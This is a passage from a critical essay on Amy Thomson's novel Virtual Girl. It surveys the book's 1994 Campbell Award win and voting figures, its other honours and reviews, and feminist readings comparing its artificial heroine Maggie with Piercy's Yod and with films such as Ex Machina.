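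Walton has the stronger case, though not by as much as her enthusiasm suggests. She reads the novel as being about "a person without being human", and the strangeness she admires is easier to see in Maggie's circumstances than in her kindness. Unlike a human child, Maggie lies switched off in the desert and watches her original die. Even sex with Marie makes her feel more isolated from humans. She still cares about them, though she doesn't share their pleasures and probably doesn't feel their hunger, so she has to sympathize across a greater difference than a child would.

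## Awards, reviews and feminist readings

Walton, who won the Campbell Award herself in 2002, also writes that Thomson "deservedly won" it "on the strength of this book". Her wording is careful, since the award goes to a writer and not to a book. "Won for *Virtual Girl*" is reasonable shorthand because this was the only novel Thomson had published.

### The Campbell Award

The award is open to new writers of fantasy as well as science fiction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *John W Campbell Award*, a writer first published in 2000 could win only in 2001 or 2002. The publisher of the magazine *Analog* founded the award in 1972 in memory of the magazine's editor John W. Campbell, who had died the year before. In 2019, after a controversy over Campbell's opinions on race and slavery, *Analog*'s editor announced that it would be renamed the Astounding Award.

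Members of each year's World Science Fiction Convention choose the award's winner. They vote on the same ballot as for the Hugo Awards, but the award is not a Hugo category, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database. It is easy to confuse with the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which a jury gives to a novel. The Memorial Award's judges withheld first place in 1994, a result the blog Dreaming About Other Worlds calls "unconscionable" in a series of posts headed *1994 World Fantasy Award Nominees*. Thomson was later a finalist for the Memorial Award with *Storyteller*.

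Thomson won the new writers' award at ConAdian, the convention held in Winnipeg from 1 to 5 September 1994. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Hugo Awards 1994* lists the other finalists as Holly Lisle, Jack Nimersheim, Carrie Richerson and Elizabeth Willey.

Flynn (1995), in *Hugo Voting*, counts only 491 final ballots that year across all the categories, compared with 841 the year before and 744 the year after. That was about 11% of the convention's advance membership, the lowest share in any year from 1971 to 1999. Flynn attributes the low turnout to geography, since conventions in Australia and the Netherlands had similar slumps. But nominations were near a record high, at 649, because the previous year's convention in San Francisco had also handed out the forms.

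Even fewer people voted on the new writers. Between 269 and 291 did so in 1985, 1990 and 1994, the three years with the lowest turnout between 1978 and 1996. Under a rule that took effect in 1993, the administrators compare each winner with "No Award", an option for voters who think nobody deserves the prize. Flynn reports that Thomson beat it by 165 votes to 41. That four-to-one ratio is slightly better than those of the new writers who won in 1993 and 1995, but it doesn't show how close any of her four rivals came.

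The votes of a few hundred convention members are weak evidence that anyone is the year's best new writer, and many of those members may not have read all five finalists. In 1989, only 51% of voters in this category ranked the winner anywhere on their ballots.

### The book's own record

*Virtual Girl* itself won no awards, but it came fifth among first novels in the annual readers' poll of *Locus*, the field's news magazine. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1994* puts Patricia Anthony's *Cold Allies* first, followed by Nicola Griffith's *Ammonite*, Mary Rosenblum's *The Drylands* and Wilhelmina Baird's *CrashCourse*. None of those four writers was a finalist in Winnipeg. Some were probably ineligible, because the two-year limit runs from a writer's first professional publication, which can be a short story. Willey, the only other Winnipeg finalist on the list, came fourteenth.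 Thomson's award therefore doesn't mean that readers thought hers was the best first novel of 1993.

The novel was also nominated for the Prometheus Award, which L. Neil Smith's *Pallas* won. *Amy Thomson*, her page in the Science Fiction Awards Database, describes the award as a prize for science fiction on libertarian themes, voted on by members of the Libertarian Futurist Society. Thomson's book is an unusual candidate because so much of it takes place in homeless shelters, but a libertarian could find plenty to like in it. The protagonist is harmless, yet the state has made her existence illegal, and she ends up running an illegal business that hurts nobody.

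The third honour was a place on the long list of the Otherwise Award, then called the James Tiptree Jr. Award, for which the jury chose 24 works from 1993. The list includes very good works that examine gender less directly than a winner would, as well as works that explore gender but disappointed the jurors. Ursula K. Le Guin gave an idea of the standard when she said of another book on the list, Robin McKinley's *Deerskin*, that a strong heroine "does not in herself constitute a genderbending novel".

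The list includes one comment on *Virtual Girl*, by Jeanne Gomoll, which is mostly plot summary. She calls the book a reworking of the Pygmalion myth, in which a man creates his perfect woman, "who then turns into a real person and leaves him". In Ovid's version, the sculptor Pygmalion is disgusted by real women and carves an ideal one out of ivory. Venus brings the statue to life and he marries her. Arnold's worries about purity resemble Pygmalion's disgust, but Ovid's statue never leaves. Gomoll's version is closer to Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1913). Like Arnold, who gives his creation a new voice, the play's professor teaches a flower seller to talk like a duchess, and she then walks out on him.

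### What reviewers liked and disliked

According to Author Wars, Carolyn Cushman reviewed the novel in the July 1993 issue of *Locus*, a month before it came out. Paula Johanson reviewed it in the magazine *Under the Ozone Hole* in March 1994. She found the book a fast read and thought Thomson was especially good at fleshing out a character in few words. She also admired the short chapters, which move the action along while showing how people fit into their world and their past.

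The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Thomson, which carries the initials of its editor John Clute, is more interested in the book's ancestry. Clute writes that it "cunningly updates" the female robot, a figure that had long made older science fiction writers uneasy. This is unusual praise for *Virtual Girl*, because most of its admirers talk about its warmth and few call it clever. (Clute had a good night in Winnipeg as well, where the printed encyclopedia he edited with Peter Nicholls won the Hugo for nonfiction.)

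Walton wrote in 2008 that "the sheer power of the storytelling" brings her back to the book. A commenter on her essay ranked *Virtual Girl* last among Thomson's novels but still thought it great for a first book. He admitted some bias, as Thomson is married to his best friend.

More recent readers have disagreed more. The reviewer at Utopia State of Mind preferred the second half because Maggie has room there to develop her own sense of the world, while the most common complaint about that half on Goodreads is its hurried ending. Both can be right, since Maggie has plenty of time in the long middle of the journey and very little in the last chapters. Goodreads reviewers also object to the technical language and to the minor characters, whom one of them called caricatures. I suspect Johanson praised the same brief character sketches that these reviewers dislike. Thomson takes Maggie across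 most of the United States in 248 pages, so she describes nearly everyone Maggie meets only briefly, which can seem either economical or stereotyped.

Readers today will probably think of two later films. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, and she eventually leaves him. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), an android escapes from the man who built her and abandons the young programmer who helped her. An essay on the feminist film site Bitch Flicks finds the same dilemma in both films, which is that nobody can choose to stay with you unless they can also leave. The essay is about the films, but it also describes Arnold's mistake. He designed Maggie without the ability to reject him so that she would stay, which made her company worth much less because she could not choose it.

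The novel differs from *Ex Machina* in what happens next. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Bella Baxter and the Machine* discusses Julie Wosk's book *Artificial Women*, which traces men's fantasies of a synthetic perfect woman back to Ovid. Wosk notes that such stories, including *Ex Machina*, often combine the appeal of a passive servant with the threat that she will turn destructive. Maggie is dangerous, but the man she kills is attacking both her and Arnold, and she later writes to Arnold to apologise for how she left. Thomson seems to have wanted a created woman who could leave without being portrayed as a monster.

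### Maggie and Yod

Lavigne has given the novel its most detailed feminist reading, first in her thesis and then in a 2013 book, *Cyberpunk Women, Feminism and Science Fiction*. She starts from Donna Haraway's essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985). Haraway hoped that the image of the cyborg, a human being with machine parts, might help people stop thinking in opposed pairs such as man and woman or human and machine.

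Early cyberpunk disappointed critics who shared that hope. Molly, the heroine of *Neuromancer*, has razors implanted in her fingers, but she worked as a prostitute to pay for them. Samantha Holland, in a study of film cyborgs that Lavigne cites, found that the males were macho and sexless while the females existed for sex. Despina Kakoudaki suggested that this keeps happening because, once a machine can pass for human, people apply their expectations about gender and race to it too. Lavigne adds that a machine that couldn't pass would presumably have little effect on how people classify themselves.

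Lavigne's own focus is artificial intelligences in human-looking bodies. Earlier cyberpunk writers had given AIs a gender without asking what it meant. In Rucker's *Software*, one male robot looks like a filing cabinet, and the female robot who flirts with him looks like a beauty salon hair dryer.

Her two best examples of something more thoughtful are Maggie and Yod. Yod is from Marge Piercy's *He, She and It* (1991), which won the Arthur C. Clarke Award in 1993. The scientist Avram builds Yod as a weapon to protect a small Jewish community from corporate rule, and gives him a complete male body because Avram can't imagine a person without a sex. A second programmer, Malkah, gives Yod a gentler side and a need for connection. Yod falls in love with her granddaughter Shira and hopes to be a husband to her and a stepfather to her son.

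In Lavigne's reading, Yod and Maggie develop in opposite directions. Yod starts from violence, which his society considers masculine, and has to balance it with tenderness. Maggie starts as one man's idea of a perfect woman, meek and eager to please, and has to learn to assert herself, which she does by merging with her security program. Lavigne argues that Maggie needs aggression to survive on the street and gentleness to make friends and find help. Both novels therefore treat "masculine" and "feminine" traits as incomplete parts of a whole person.

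Lavigne also connects Maggie with an older tradition by drawing on the critic Jane Donawerth's study of machine women in science fiction by women. Donawerth argues that the role of servant is what dehumanises these characters, and that the women who write them will not let them stay in it. This argument fits Maggie well, and it also explains why Gomoll could describe the book accurately without mentioning masculinity, since a servant who learns to put herself first is a familiar story whatever her sex.

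The comparison with Yod fits where the two characters end up very well, but it is less exact about how they get there. Malkah deliberately programmed Yod to be tender, so he has both halves from the beginning, and his trouble is that Avram still wants a weapon. Nobody intended Maggie to have a second half; Arnold left it out, and she acquired it only after mishearing him.

Their endings differ even more. Yod blows himself up, along with Avram and the laboratory, so that nobody can make another conscious weapon. Malkah concludes that creating a conscious being as a tool is a disaster, and that it is better to turn people partly into machines. She would surely say the same about Arnold's project, and Thomson's novel partly supports her, since Maggie can be happy only after escaping the purpose he built her for. But Thomson does not think such a project has to end in disaster for the machine,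 and Maggie spends the end of her book building bodies for other minds.

A sceptic could object that calling Maggie's ability to defend herself her "masculine" side keeps the old division between masculine and feminine and merely gives her both. Lavigne would answer that society assigns these labels, and that in the novel Arnold does so himself by deciding which manners suit a girl. She also discusses the critic Joan Gordon's complaint about heroines who are "tough soldiers", strong only because they behave like men. That complaint doesn't apply to Maggie, because she stays gentle when she learns to fight. I still find "masculine" more useful for describing what Arnold suppressed than what Maggie becomes.

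### Skin, sex and Marie

Lavigne finds another challenge to Arnold's ideal on page 72, where Maggie showers with other women. Maggie notices that one is fat, another is painfully thin, and the older women's skin is looser than the young women's, and she wonders whether her own will ever be "as interesting". Cyberpunk had mostly offered sleek women like Molly, and Lavigne reads this scene as part of a wider effort by women writers to show ordinary, ageing bodies as attractive. The scene works because nobody has yet told Maggie which bodies she should admire, so she finds the women's variety more interesting than the perfect body Arnold worked so hard to give her.

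Of the human characters, Marie, or Murray, comes closest to Maggie's mixture of roles. On page 168 Murray tells Maggie that he likes everybody but can't sleep with anyone "without being either Marie or Murray". He becomes whichever one the other person expects. Maggie asks why he can't be both, and he says that is just the way he is. On page 171, after they have slept together, he thanks her because she expected nothing and he could be who he wanted to be.

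Lavigne sees a pattern here, since Yod and the artificial samurai in Victor Milan's *Cybernetic Samurai* (1985) also have their first sexual experience with a bisexual partner. She argues that these machines unsettle the division between men and women much as bisexual people unsettle the division between gay and straight. Thomson's scene supports this better than a general theory would, because it gives a practical reason. Maggie has no settled expectations of men and women in bed, so for once Murray doesn't have to meet any.

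Lavigne also calls this character a drag queen and uses "he", as Thomson does in the scene on page 168. Neither Lavigne's wording nor the Goodreads reviewer's description of Marie as a trans woman quite fits someone who moves between two voices and two names and is unhappy mainly about having to choose. Some readers today might prefer a word like "genderfluid", which was not in common use in 1993. Thomson treats the character sympathetically and lets Murray explain himself. A weakness of the portrayal is that the scene also serves to teach Maggie about humans.

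The same scene supports Lavigne's own reservation about her argument. Maggie and Yod are not human, she writes, so they can't show that humans can combine masculine and feminine traits. Maggie becomes whole and happy, but she also moves away from the human race. Lavigne finds a better example in Nili, an electronically enhanced woman in Piercy's novel who is both an assassin and a good mother, but Nili is only a minor character.

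I think the reservation is right about Maggie's solution. She joins two programs in a single conversation, which no person can do, and Murray, a human with the same problem, says flatly that he can't be both. The reservation does less damage to the novel's account of how someone learns a gender role, since Arnold's lessons in femininity would work on a human child too.

### Influence

*Virtual Girl* has no documented influence on AI research or policy. The nearest evidence comes from Lavigne, who originally planned to study how cyberpunk affected the internet. She found that the first wave of writers had affected it a great deal. Gibson coined "cyberspace", Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) popularised "avatar", and programmers named companies and online worlds after places and firms in these novels. Women's cyberpunk came too late to have the same effect, because by the mid-1990s the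 internet was open to the public and no longer shaped only by the small group who had built it.

She also compared Google hits, while warning that the method was inexact. *Neuromancer* had about 1.27 million, and "Virtual Girl" with Thomson's name had 15,300. Piercy's prize-winning novel had only 22,000, so the gap with *Neuromancer* had at least as much to do with the whole second wave as with Thomson. The book doesn't seem to have influenced many novelists either, since Lavigne notes that artificial minds in human-looking bodies did not last long as leading characters in cyberpunk.

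Its effect on individual readers is easier to find. One reader who replied to Walton's essay had come across the American paperback as a teenager in a branch library in the English Midlands, with no idea how it had got there. The reader still remembered the excitement of finding a copy for sale a few years later.
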